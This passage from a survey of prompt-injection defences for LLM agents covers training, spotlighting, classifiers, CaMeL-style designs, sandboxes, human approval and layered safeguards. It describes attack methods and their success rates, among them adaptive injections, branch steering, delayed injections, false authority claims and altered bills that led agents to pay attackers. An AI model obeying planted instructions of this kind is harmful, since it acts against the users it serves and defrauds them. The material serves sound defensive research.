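They then paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bounty for success. Attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained version, although they made more attempts per task against the trained one (52 on average, compared with 33). Adding a monitor that checked each answer reduced the rate to 7.1%. Training made the model's chat answers slightly worse. They won 66% of comparisons with those of an older OpenAI model, down from 71%.

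Four ranks may also be too few. A company's assistant might have to put a director's email above a colleague's, and both above a supplier's. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on conflicts among many levels of authority. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, resolved 42.7% correctly, and GPT-5.4 resolved 39.4%. Human checks suggested that at least 80% was possible. OpenAI had reported more than 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels.

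### Preference training

*SecAlign* (2024) treated resistance to injection as a preference that a model could learn from pairs of good and bad answers. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) extended the method to agents in *Meta-SecAlign*. The application puts untrusted text in a message with its own role, and the training examples include simulated injections in that message. In one example, the user asks for a recipe, and the untrusted text contains the name of a dish followed by a question about the history of yoga. The good answer gives the recipe, and the bad one answers the question about yoga.

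Let x be the text with the injection, g the good answer and b the bad one. Let π be the model in training and π₀ a fixed copy from before training. The training minimises −log σ(βm), where

m = log[π(g|x) / π₀(g|x)] − log[π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)].

The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the probability of the good answer relative to the bad one rises above its level in the original model. The comparison with the original also discourages the model from changing too much and losing its other abilities.

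The original SecAlign usually placed the injection at the end of the text, so models learned to ignore the last instruction. In many agent tasks the last instruction is the user's request, so the model returned a blank reply. On AgentDojo, a common test of tool-using agents, a 70-billion-weight model trained this way completed 15.5% of ordinary tasks. When Chen and colleagues put about half the injections at the beginning instead, the model completed 84.5%. The injections in AgentDojo's static test succeeded 1.9% of the time against this version, compared with 14.7% before any defensive training.

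### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting needs no training. The application changes how untrusted text looks, for example by surrounding it with special markers, and includes an instruction in the system prompt not to obey anything inside them. The 2025 study discussed below tested a version in which the markers surround the trusted text instead. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model reads it last.

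A developer can add either method to almost any model in an afternoon. But the markers are only more tokens in the same sequence, so they work only if the model follows them. An attacker doesn't need to remove them if the planted text leads the model to treat the extra action as part of the user's task.

### Classifiers and false alarms

A classifier is a program, often a small language model, that estimates how likely a text is to contain particular content, such as an injection. If the estimate passes a threshold, the application can block the text, warn the main model or ask a person. Some classifiers check documents and requests before the main model reads them, and others check its answers.

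Claude for Chrome combines a model trained to resist injections with classifiers that scan all untrusted content. When a classifier flags something, the software changes how Claude behaves. Anthropic tested these defenses with an attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without the added safeguards, 7.6% with the safeguards from the product's first release, and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic says even a 1% rate is a meaningful risk.

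Anthropic published no false-alarm rate with these figures, although false alarms matter a lot when injections are rare. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 99% of injections but also flags 1% of clean documents. In a million documents, it will catch 99 of the 100 injections and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one in 100 of its alarms will be right.

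In general, if a share p of documents contain injections, and the detector catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the chance that an alarm is right is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

If one document in 100 contained an injection, half of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If one in 10,000 did, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% to match that. Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

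An office assistant that reads 1,000 documents a day would raise about ten false alarms a day and encounter a real injection every ten days. If the software blocked every flagged document, the office would lose about ten legitimate documents a day. If it asked an employee about each one, the employee would see about 100 false alarms for every real injection, and would probably start approving flagged documents without reading them. Warning the model would disrupt work less, because the model could still do the task, but more cautiously.

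Misuse filters are classifiers that look for harmful requests and answers, such as help with hacking or fraud. Most people who ask about security or money have lawful reasons, so the same arithmetic applies. False alarms also fall unevenly across users. If security testers made 1% of all lawful requests, a filter that blocked every one of theirs and nobody else's would have a false-alarm rate of only 1%. Filters are likely to err in roughly this way because the same information can be used for both testing and attacks. Filters also often miss fraud altogether, as they did with the friendly messages in the simulated romance scams described in the previous section.

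Weak misuse classifiers have delayed model releases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, described steps the company had taken to develop AI more carefully. These included pausing the general release of new frontier models until the company improves its misuse classifiers, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Amodei explained that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It is unclear from this explanation whether they missed too many harmful requests, blocked too many lawful ones, or both.

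### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

A detector's 99% catch rate applies only to the kinds of attacks used to test it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, typically using static tests or generic automated attacks.

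For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power. Software tried an attack, measured how close it came to succeeding and revised it. The researchers also tested most of the defences against injection in a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

| Type of defence | Defence | Result of the automated adaptive attack |
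|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO (against jailbreaks) | 96–98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | 100% |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% each |
| Detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
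| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

In static tests, attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. But contest participants defeated every challenge. On a selected set of challenges that both people and the automated search attempted, people collectively succeeded every time and the search succeeded 69% of the time.

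These are worst-case results. The software attacking the detectors had access to their confidence scores, which a stranger sending an email normally can't see. But MELON's 76% came from an attack designed without knowledge of the defence, so secrecy alone gave it little protection. The defences faced different tests, so the table isn't a ranking.

The detectors failed partly because many successful injections looked like ordinary office instructions. To catch these, a detector would have to flag much more legitimate mail. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. They also point out that no experiment can prove a defence robust. At best, an experiment can show that a serious attempt to break the defence failed.

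### Revised defences

Researchers have since revised Meta-SecAlign at least twice. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a fault in its training formula. The formula keeps the new model close to the original, but it compares them on text that contains an injection, which easily misleads the original. This holds the new model near the behaviour that the training is meant to remove. *SecPO* instead replaces π₀(g|x) and π₀(b|x) with the probabilities the original gives those answers when it reads the same text without the injection. It also trains the model on much stronger attacks, each the best of up to 240 attempts.

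Chen and colleagues then repeated the attack from *The Attacker Moves Second* on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, with 800 attempts at each of 80 tasks. The attack succeeded on 81.3% of tasks when the model had no defensive training, 78.8% with the older Meta-SecAlign training and 8.8% with the new training. Because 8.8% is only seven tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 17%. The improvement is still large, and scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed.

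In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) scored each token of a model's answer instead of the whole answer, because a misled model often does both the user's task and the attacker's in one response. A model trained specifically to attack each defence succeeded 94.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% against their model. On AgentDojo's static test, the rates were 5.5% and 4.7%, so a developer who ran only that test would have seen little reason to switch.

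*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) trained a small model to reason about whether each action served the user's task. Adaptive attacks succeeded 50.0% of the time after training on static attacks alone, and 17.5% after training on stronger ones. Adding the reasoning reduced the success rate to 7.5%.

Chawin Sitawarin worked on both *The Attacker Moves Second* and *SecPO*, so the repeated attack is probably faithful to the original. But *SecPO* and *SecOPD* tested their own defences, and all their adaptive attackers were automated. In the 2025 study, people found attacks that the software missed.

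*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) retested the older Meta-SecAlign model and found a different weakness. Immediate injections never succeeded, but 11.8% of delayed ones did. In a delayed injection, the planted instruction takes effect only after a later, harmless message from the user. By then the instruction was part of the conversation history, and the model had been trained to ignore instructions only in newly arrived data.

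In a second test of prompt sandwiching, Guo and colleagues found that it helped the original GPT-5-Mini resist attacks with little loss of capability. After they trained the model to prioritize instructions by authority, adding such measures gave smaller gains, reduced capability more and sometimes made the model less robust.

### Emails that look legitimate

All these defences rely on attacks being recognisably different from legitimate business. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this assumption with 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause. In one pair about a supplier agreement, one email says that company policy has already authorised the user's email assistant to send an acknowledgement, and the other says only that an automated reply would be fine.

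They ran two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard detector on all 8,400 emails to see whether it scored the emails claiming authority higher than the neutral ones. The AUROCs (the same measure as the AUC in the section on memorised data) were 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

The design of the experiment partly explains this result. Neither email contains the kind of wording the detectors are built to flag, and the claim of authority might be true. A program that reads only the email can't determine whether the company has such a policy or what the user asked the assistant to do.

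Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and Meta-SecAlign, a version of it trained to resist injection. Both models can see the user's request. When the user asked only for a summary, any reply to the sender was unauthorised. Llama replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority, and Meta-SecAlign replied to 88.2%.

The trained version also replied more often to the neutral emails (85.1%, compared with 49.8%). False authority therefore added only three or four percentage points in either model, and most of the increase came from the trained version replying more often to all emails. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training taught the model to resist recognisable injection patterns, or assumed simpler situations than one in which the assistant may sometimes act on an email. They did not test either explanation.

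The training also made the model worse at reporting attacks. In a test with 4,300 injections from the LLMail-Inject contest, both models had to summarise emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither sent an unauthorised message, but the ordinary model flagged 89.8% of the injections and the trained one 54.6%.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can solve this problem completely. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. An agent that accepts such claims will pay a liar, but rejecting them would mean refusing an honest colleague. The argument is informal and assumes that the agent cannot check the claim. If the agent could look up the approval in the company's records, it could pay the honest colleague and refuse the liar.

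Training has nevertheless made models better at resisting injections they can recognise. The very low attack success rates for GPT-6 Astra reported earlier are one example. Some of this progress extends to subtler attacks. Chen and colleagues tested the *SecPO* model on 481 cases where the planted request resembled the user's own. In one, the user wanted a medical diagnosis and the planted text asked for a plausible but wrong one. These attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time against SecPO, compared with 55.1% against Meta-SecAlign.

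But *SecPO* is designed for applications that correctly label untrusted text and never need the model to follow instructions in it. In the other half of the paired-email experiment, the user had asked the assistant to reply, so ignoring the sender's request for an acknowledgement would have been a mistake.

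## Limiting what a misled model can do

Training and filters make a model less likely to act on planted text. A system-level defence is ordinary software that limits the damage when the model acts on it anyway. The developer assumes that someone will eventually mislead the model, and decides in advance which files it can open, whom it can write to and which actions need approval. The software enforces these limits however persuasive an attacker's email is.

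### Three abilities in one agent

The most dangerous agents have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out, the "lethal trifecta" described earlier. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that data can leave by almost any route, including a tool that loads an image or shows the user a link. Companies have usually fixed such flaws by closing the route out, but they can't do this for users who combine tools from several suppliers. Sometimes a single tool has all three abilities. A connector for GitHub, the code-sharing site, could read public reports that anyone can file, open private repositories and publish changes.

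Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should do no more than two of three things: process untrustworthy input, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and change anything or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should have human supervision or another reliable check. Meta's rule is broader than Willison's because it also covers actions that don't send data out, such as deleting a file.

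Meta applies the rule to an email assistant much like the one in the accounts office. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, or it could read all mail but have no access to private data. A third arrangement would let it read all mail and private data, but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Only the third would suit an accounts office, which has to read suppliers' mail and look up their payments.

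An agent's permissions can also change partway through a task. It might research something on the open web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta treats a new session as a fresh start, but a false note in the agent's stored memory would carry over into it.

David C cites a simpler rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. After opening a stranger's email, an assistant could do only what the stranger could, so it couldn't search the shared files. This rule removes the confused deputy problem, but taken literally, it would also stop the assistant from answering a supplier's question about a late payment. To be useful, the assistant has to be able to search the files after reading the email, without letting the email control the search.

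### CaMeL

In 2023 Willison proposed limiting what a misled model can do by splitting the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. It stores its answer under a label, and the privileged model can use that label to tell the software to display or send the answer without seeing the answer itself.

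In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich developed this idea into a system called CaMeL. Willison explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). Suppose someone in the accounts office asks the assistant to find the invoice number and contact address in a supplier's last email and send that invoice's payment record to that address.

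1. The privileged model sees only this request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the two details, finds the record and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the invoice number and the address. The program specifies the form of each answer, so the address must at least look like an email address.
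4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. The policy might always allow the assistant to read mail, but allow it to send mail only to a trusted address. For any other address, the software asks the user.

The labels follow the data through the program. If S(v) is the set of sources of a value v and R(v) is the set of people who may read it, then a value made from a and b has sources S(a) ∪ S(b) and readers R(a) ∩ R(b). A letter that combines a supplier's email with a salary file is therefore partly untrusted, and the software can send it only to someone allowed to read both.

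A hidden instruction in the supplier's email to search for bank details has no effect, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model has no tools. The attacker might instead get the quarantined model to return the wrong address, which would have worked against Willison's original design. In CaMeL, the address carries a label showing that it came from the email, so the policy stops the message or refers it to the user.

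CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add an action to the program or supply a value that the policy reserves for trusted sources. This guarantee holds only if the interpreter and the tools work correctly and the policies are right. The user's request and the tool descriptions must also be free of injected instructions, because the privileged model reads both when it writes the program. An article pasted into the request, for example, would go straight to that model. When the policy refers a decision to the user, the guarantee also depends on the user answering correctly. Debenedetti and colleagues say they have not fully solved prompt injection, partly because someone has to write and maintain the policies.

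The design may also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so a small model on the user's own computer could read the emails, and the company that runs the planning model would never receive them.

### Simpler designs

Many applications can use a simpler defence. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

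| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is only in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change what a planned call contains, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for its own document |
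| Dual model | A quarantined model reads, and a privileged model acts | Falsify the values or drafts that the quarantined model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before it reads any outside data, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program handles, unless a policy prevents it |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the removal |

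Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. In the map-reduce design, an attacker who plants a malicious file can only get that file counted as an invoice, and could achieve the same by sending an ordinary invoice.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a fixed plan would rarely make an email and calendar assistant less useful, because the choice and order of its actions seldom need to depend on what the emails say. This is convincing for a request to send today's schedule to a manager, but less so for a request to do whatever the manager's latest email asks, because the assistant can't plan those actions before reading the email.

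A plan also gives little protection if the planned tools are too general. An assistant that organises files might commit to using only search and move tools, but planted text could still lead it to find sensitive files and move them to a public folder.

### Agents that operate a screen

CaMeL's policies work because tool calls include details the policies can check, such as an email's recipient. Some agents look at a screen and click on it, and a click at a given position could log in, delete a file or open a malicious site. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to these agents. The planning model never sees the screen, so it must plan in advance for every situation it can foresee, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. A quarantined vision model then answers questions about the screen, and the interpreter uses the answers to choose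 a branch of the plan. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for the text-based tasks in AgentDojo.

The paper's best-known result is that this design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 109 tasks without protection on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer work. With protection, the agent completed 62 of those tasks (57%) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first attempt. The 28% figure is therefore more relevant to someone who needs the job done once. Part of the loss may be due to chance, since an unprotected agent wouldn't repeat all of its successes either.

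An attacker can't add an action to such a plan, but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one demonstration, the agent clicked on an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice, which took it to the attacker's site. The researchers tried checking the vision model's answers against the page's code and against other models. These checks stopped some attacks but not others. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes limiting the destinations and tools allowed in each branch, and asking the user for any critical value that no approved source can supply.

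### Adaptive tests of ten defences

All twelve defences that failed in *The Attacker Moves Second* relied on prompts, training or detection. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two prompting methods, four filters and four system-level defences against an attacker with fewer advantages than the one in the earlier study. A language model wrote the planted text and revised it over six rounds. It was told only how often the text had succeeded, not which defence it faced or exactly what the user would ask.

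The system-level defences included CaMeL, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE. Progent derives a set of permitted tool calls from the user's request and updates it as the task proceeds. DRIFT plans a sequence of calls and uses a language model to check each action against that plan. ROPE blocks a sensitive value, such as the payee of a transfer, if it came from untrusted content rather than the user. The table gives percentages for agents using GPT-4o-mini, an old and easily misled model, on banking, messaging and travel tasks.

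| Defence | Type | Tasks completed without an attack | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7 | 58.6 | 52.4 |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 59.6 | 51.7 | 46.8 |
| PIGuard | Filter | 43.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| DataFilter | Filter | 64.9 | 12.6 | 33.4 |
| DRIFT | System-level | 49.1 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| Progent | System-level | 63.2 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| ROPE | System-level | 59.6 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
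| CaMeL | System-level | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

PIGuard blocked every static attack but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. The rates for the system-level defences changed much less. Some adaptive rates are lower than the static ones because Ma and colleagues required the attacker to write new text. A real attacker could use whichever text worked better, so the higher figure in each row is more relevant.

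CaMeL gave the best protection but also reduced task completion the most for four of the five models tested. Completion fell from 70.2% to 40.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 77.2% to 52.6% with GPT-5.4-mini. Adaptive attacks against Haiku succeeded only 1.8% of the time without any defence and 0.5% of the time with CaMeL. A developer using a model that already resists most attacks would therefore give up 30 percentage points of task completion for a small measured gain in security. The stronger argument for CaMeL is that its protection shouldn't weaken much against better attackers. These figures exclude AgentDojo's office tasks because the agents completed too few of them for the test to be informative.

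How much these defences reduce task completion depends heavily on the kind of work. On a second set of tasks, covering code repositories, shopping and daily life, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% with no defence, 43.3% with ROPE and only 6.7% with Progent. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on these tasks because it would have needed extensive new policies, and they cite an earlier evaluation in which no model completed any of them with CaMeL. ROPE did well throughout, although several of its developers also built AutoDojo.

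System-level defences have also failed to help in some settings. Nguyen and colleagues added Progent and a simplified version of CaMeL to agents working in a terminal, and neither clearly reduced attacks. A likely reason is that a terminal is one very general tool, so permission to use it allows almost anything. Progent also cut task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The researchers limit their conclusion to their own adaptations of the two defences.

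#### Vague requests

In *AutoDojo*, Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when the user left more for the agent to decide. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user stated the action and all its details, such as a change to a given address. The rate rose to 31.1% when the user stated the action but left details to a document, such as a request to pay the bill in a certain file. It reached 54.2% when the user left even the action open, such as a request to do everything on an online to-do list.

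The last figure comes from only 24 attack cases based on four requests. On the second set of tasks, the repository and shopping requests followed the same pattern, but the daily-life requests did not. The explanation is still plausible, because if a user asks for everything on a list, an attacker only has to add an item that looks like it belongs.

Progent, DRIFT and ROPE mostly avoided this weakness. For many open-ended requests, Progent and DRIFT permitted only tools that read data, so a payment added by an attacker couldn't go through. A payment the user had put on the list would presumably have failed too.

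### Sandboxes and narrow permissions

Older security measures that don't depend on understanding the task can also limit the damage. One is a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network connections an agent can use. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an injection with little effect in a tight sandbox could expose private data if the agent had broad access to files and stored passwords. Some products let an agent browse while logged out of the user's accounts. Others automatically fetch a web address only if it is already publicly indexed, which blocks leaks that put stolen data in a new address.

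These measures work best when the job is narrow. A program that converts documents may never need internet access, but an assistant that replies to suppliers needs it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since someone has to configure each new capability.

Narrow permissions have a similar limitation. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. The assistant's login to the accounts system allows it to make payments, but doesn't show that anyone wanted a particular payment. A company could grant each permission for one task and withdraw it afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum considers this promising but awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

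### Human confirmation

When software can't determine whether an action is legitimate, it can require the user's approval. This works only if the user reads the request. People who see many requests start approving them without much attention, which is known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the company also hired 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

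The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than programmers whose files were at risk. But programmers also avoid permission requests. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off.

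Anthropic now uses an automated check by default, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The check is a classifier, so it has the weaknesses described in the previous section. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

Asking users for approval less often should help. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections probably had nothing to do with security, but they suggest that people do read plans. Users could review CaMeL's program as a plan, because it exists before the agent acts.

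Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn developers against exempting actions that look safe, such as emails to coworkers, from the user's review. A misled assistant could write to a coworker in the user's name and ask for approval of something sensitive. They also point out that even a careful user may miss data hidden in a draft as invisible characters. Checking is harder still for someone who listens to the assistant through a phone or watch.

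### False content in a permitted action

Ma and colleagues describe an attack that required no action beyond what the user requested. The user asked an agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker had altered the bill to name the attacker's account. PIGuard looks for text that reads like an instruction, which the altered bill did not. The agent paid the attacker and reported that it had settled the bill.

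A fixed plan wouldn't have prevented this, because the plan would have been to read the bill and pay it. CaMeL's labels would show that the account number came from the file, but a genuine bill's account number would come from there too. If the policy blocks all such numbers, the assistant can't pay bills this way. If it requires the user's approval, the user may compare the payment with the bill and find that they match.

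The office needs a second source for the account number, such as its record of earlier payments to the same supplier. Ordinary software can compare the two numbers without relying on a model's judgment. The comparison doesn't help with a new supplier, or with an existing one that really has changed banks. In those cases an employee could call the supplier, using a phone number that didn't come from the bill.

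Text is harder to check than an account number. A policy can control who receives the assistant's summary but can't verify that the summary is true. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answer among the harms its rule doesn't address. If a supplier's email falsely says that a delivery has arrived, the assistant may repeat the claim to a manager, who then approves the payment.

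## What several layers of defence can guarantee

When the accounts office receives a false bill, the model may detect something odd, a classifier may flag the bill, a policy may block payments to unknown accounts, and a spending limit may keep the loss small. Companies combine defences because each one has gaps. The combined protection depends on what kind of assurance each defence gives and on whether the same attacks get past all of them.

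### Three kinds of assurance

A proved property, such as CaMeL's fixed program or the limit set by differential privacy, holds for every attack that fits the proof's assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet. A proof covers only the property it states, so CaMeL's guarantee can hold while the agent pays a false bill.

The protection that training, classifiers and refusals provide can only be measured as a rate, such as the share of attacks that succeed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model refused 93.75% of harmful tasks when operating a computer, compared with 81.70% for Opus 4.8. The improvement was mostly on requests to compile information about private individuals or to produce fraudulent documents. However, the test had only 112 tasks, and differently worded tasks could give a different rate.

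A cap on damage limits what an attacker can gain from a successful attack. If software prevents an assistant from paying more than $500 at a time, no email can make it send $5,000 in one payment. The cap doesn't make an attack less likely, and it has to cover the total across payments, since ten payments of $500 would also lose $5,000.

| Abuse | Proved property | Measured rate | Cap on damage |
|---|---|---|---|
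| Prompt injection | CaMeL's fixed program | Training, marking, classifiers, human approval | Sandboxes, narrow permissions |
| Privacy loss | Differential privacy, for training data | Refusals, output filters, unlearning | Withholding data, separate accounts, short retention |
| Fraud | Cryptographic signatures, for who sent a message | Refusals, scam detection, account bans | Spending limits, lists of approved payees |

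The provable guarantees are weakest for fraud, because a signature can't show that a genuine company is telling the truth. Privacy loss is harder to reverse, because a bank can sometimes recover a payment but nobody can recall a file that a stranger has copied. A cap on privacy loss therefore has to be in place before the disclosure.

A cap on the loss from each attack is most useful when the measured success rate turns out to be wrong. If an assistant faces n attacks in a year, each succeeds with probability r, and none can take more than c, the expected loss is at most nrc. Without the cap, no such limit could be calculated. With 1,000 attacks, a 0.5% success rate and a $500 cap, the limit is $2,500. If attackers find a better method and the success rate rises to 10%, the limit becomes $50,000, which would hurt a small company.

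### When layers fail together

Suppose an attack has to get past three layers of defence, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the three layers together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks. If every layer misses the same attacks, the three together still miss 10%, and the second and third layers add no protection.

In general, if A, B and C are the events that each layer misses an attack, the chance that all three miss it is

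P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

The middle term is the rate at which the second layer misses attacks that got past the first. Testing the second layer on its own measures P(B), which may be much lower.

Real defences probably fall somewhere between the two extremes. Suppose 5% of attacks look so much like ordinary business that they pass every layer, while the layers catch the rest independently. If each layer misses 10% of all attacks, it must miss about 5.3% of the easier ones. Three layers together then miss 5.01% of all attacks, fifty times the rate if all failures were independent, and a fourth layer would lower this only to 5.00%. An attacker who learns which emails get through will send more of that kind, which will push the share that gets through above 5%.

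False alarms accumulate too. If each of three layers wrongly blocks 1% of clean documents, together they block between 1% and 3%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

Layers are more likely to fail independently if they rely on different information. Two classifiers trained on similar attacks tend to miss the same emails. The comparison of account numbers described earlier ignores the email's wording, so persuasive writing does not affect it.

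Meta combines a classifier that looks for injections with a program that audits the agent's behaviour. According to VentureBeat, the combination reduced attack success on the AgentDojo test from 17.6% to 1.75%. However, AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attacks, and the classifier comes from the same Prompt Guard family that scored near chance on the paired emails described earlier.

### Anthropic's browser results

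The most detailed public figures on layered defences come from Anthropic's tests of agents that use a web browser. Professional red-teamers found attacks in 129 web environments, and each model faced ten attempts in each. Anthropic ran the tests with and without its safeguards. The table gives percentages for models that reason in writing before they act.

| Model and safeguards | Attempts, without | Attempts, with | Scenarios, without | Scenarios, with |
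|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, May 2026 safeguards | 50.7 | 23.6 | 76.0 | 46.5 |
| Mythos Preview, May 2026 safeguards | 5.9 | 2.4 | 14.0 | 6.2 |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 safeguards | 31.5 | 0.5 | 62.8 | 3.9 |
| Opus 4.8, auto mode, July 2026 | 31.5 | 0.08 | 62.8 | 0.8 |
| Opus 5, auto mode, July 2026 | 3.7 | 0 | 8.5 | 0 |

Auto mode has two layers. Probes, small detectors trained on the model's internal activity, check incoming text for planted instructions. A classifier then checks the agent's tool calls and blocks dangerous ones. With auto mode on, one attempt in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none against Opus 5. Better safeguards contributed, and so did better training, since Opus 5 was far more resistant than Opus 4.8 even without safeguards.

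Anthropic says the two layers "fail independently" because one acts on data coming in and the other on actions going out. Checking at different points should help, but it doesn't guarantee statistical independence. An instruction that resembles the user's own request could get past the probe, and the resulting tool call could get past the classifier. The browser results give only the layers' combined effect, so outsiders can't calculate how often both layers miss the same attack.

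The May results show why multiplying separate rates is risky. The safeguards stopped about 98% of the attacks that would have beaten Opus 4.8, but about 59% of those that would have beaten Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was much more resistant than Opus 4.8 without safeguards, but easier to attack with them. Applying the safeguards' miss rate for Opus 4.8 to Mythos Preview would have predicted an attack success rate of about 0.1%, but the measured rate was 2.4%. Attacks strong enough to beat Mythos Preview may also be harder to detect. But the safeguards did even worse with Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, so they may simply have worked better with some models than with others.

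How much safeguards help also depends on the setting. In coding tasks, probes reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18% of attempts, and the number of scenarios breached from 13 to 4 out of 40. When Opus 4.8 operated a computer through its graphical interface, safeguards reduced the success rate per attempt only from 7.14% to 5.11%. Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit from them after 200 attempts per scenario.

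The zero for Opus 5 also has a margin of error. With no successes in 129 scenarios, the true share of similar scenarios that an attacker could breach within ten attempts might still be as high as 2.3%. Anthropic also apparently reused its May attacks in the July test, since Opus 4.8's results without safeguards are identical in both system cards. Anthropic explained in May that the red-teamers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7 and that it had then tried them on other models. If so, the zero shows that attacks designed for an older model no longer work, but it is weaker evidence of how well Opus 5 and auto mode would resist an attacker who studied them directly.

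These rates apply to Anthropic's own products. VentureBeat points out that companies building their own agents on Anthropic's programming interface get the model without these safeguards, so they should expect a rate closer to the unprotected one.

### The argument that some attacks will always work

The earlier travel refund example illustrated why Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think no fixed policy can stop every attack without blocking honest requests. Their argument has four steps.

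1. Some fact would make the action proper, such as the department head's approval of the refund.
2. An attacker can falsely state that fact.
3. When the agent has to decide, it often can't check whether the statement is true.
4. A rule that rejects all such statements will also reject the honest ones.

They extend this to judgements about what the user would want. An email might say that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. A quick confirmation serves the user if that is true, but the claim itself is the attack if it is false.

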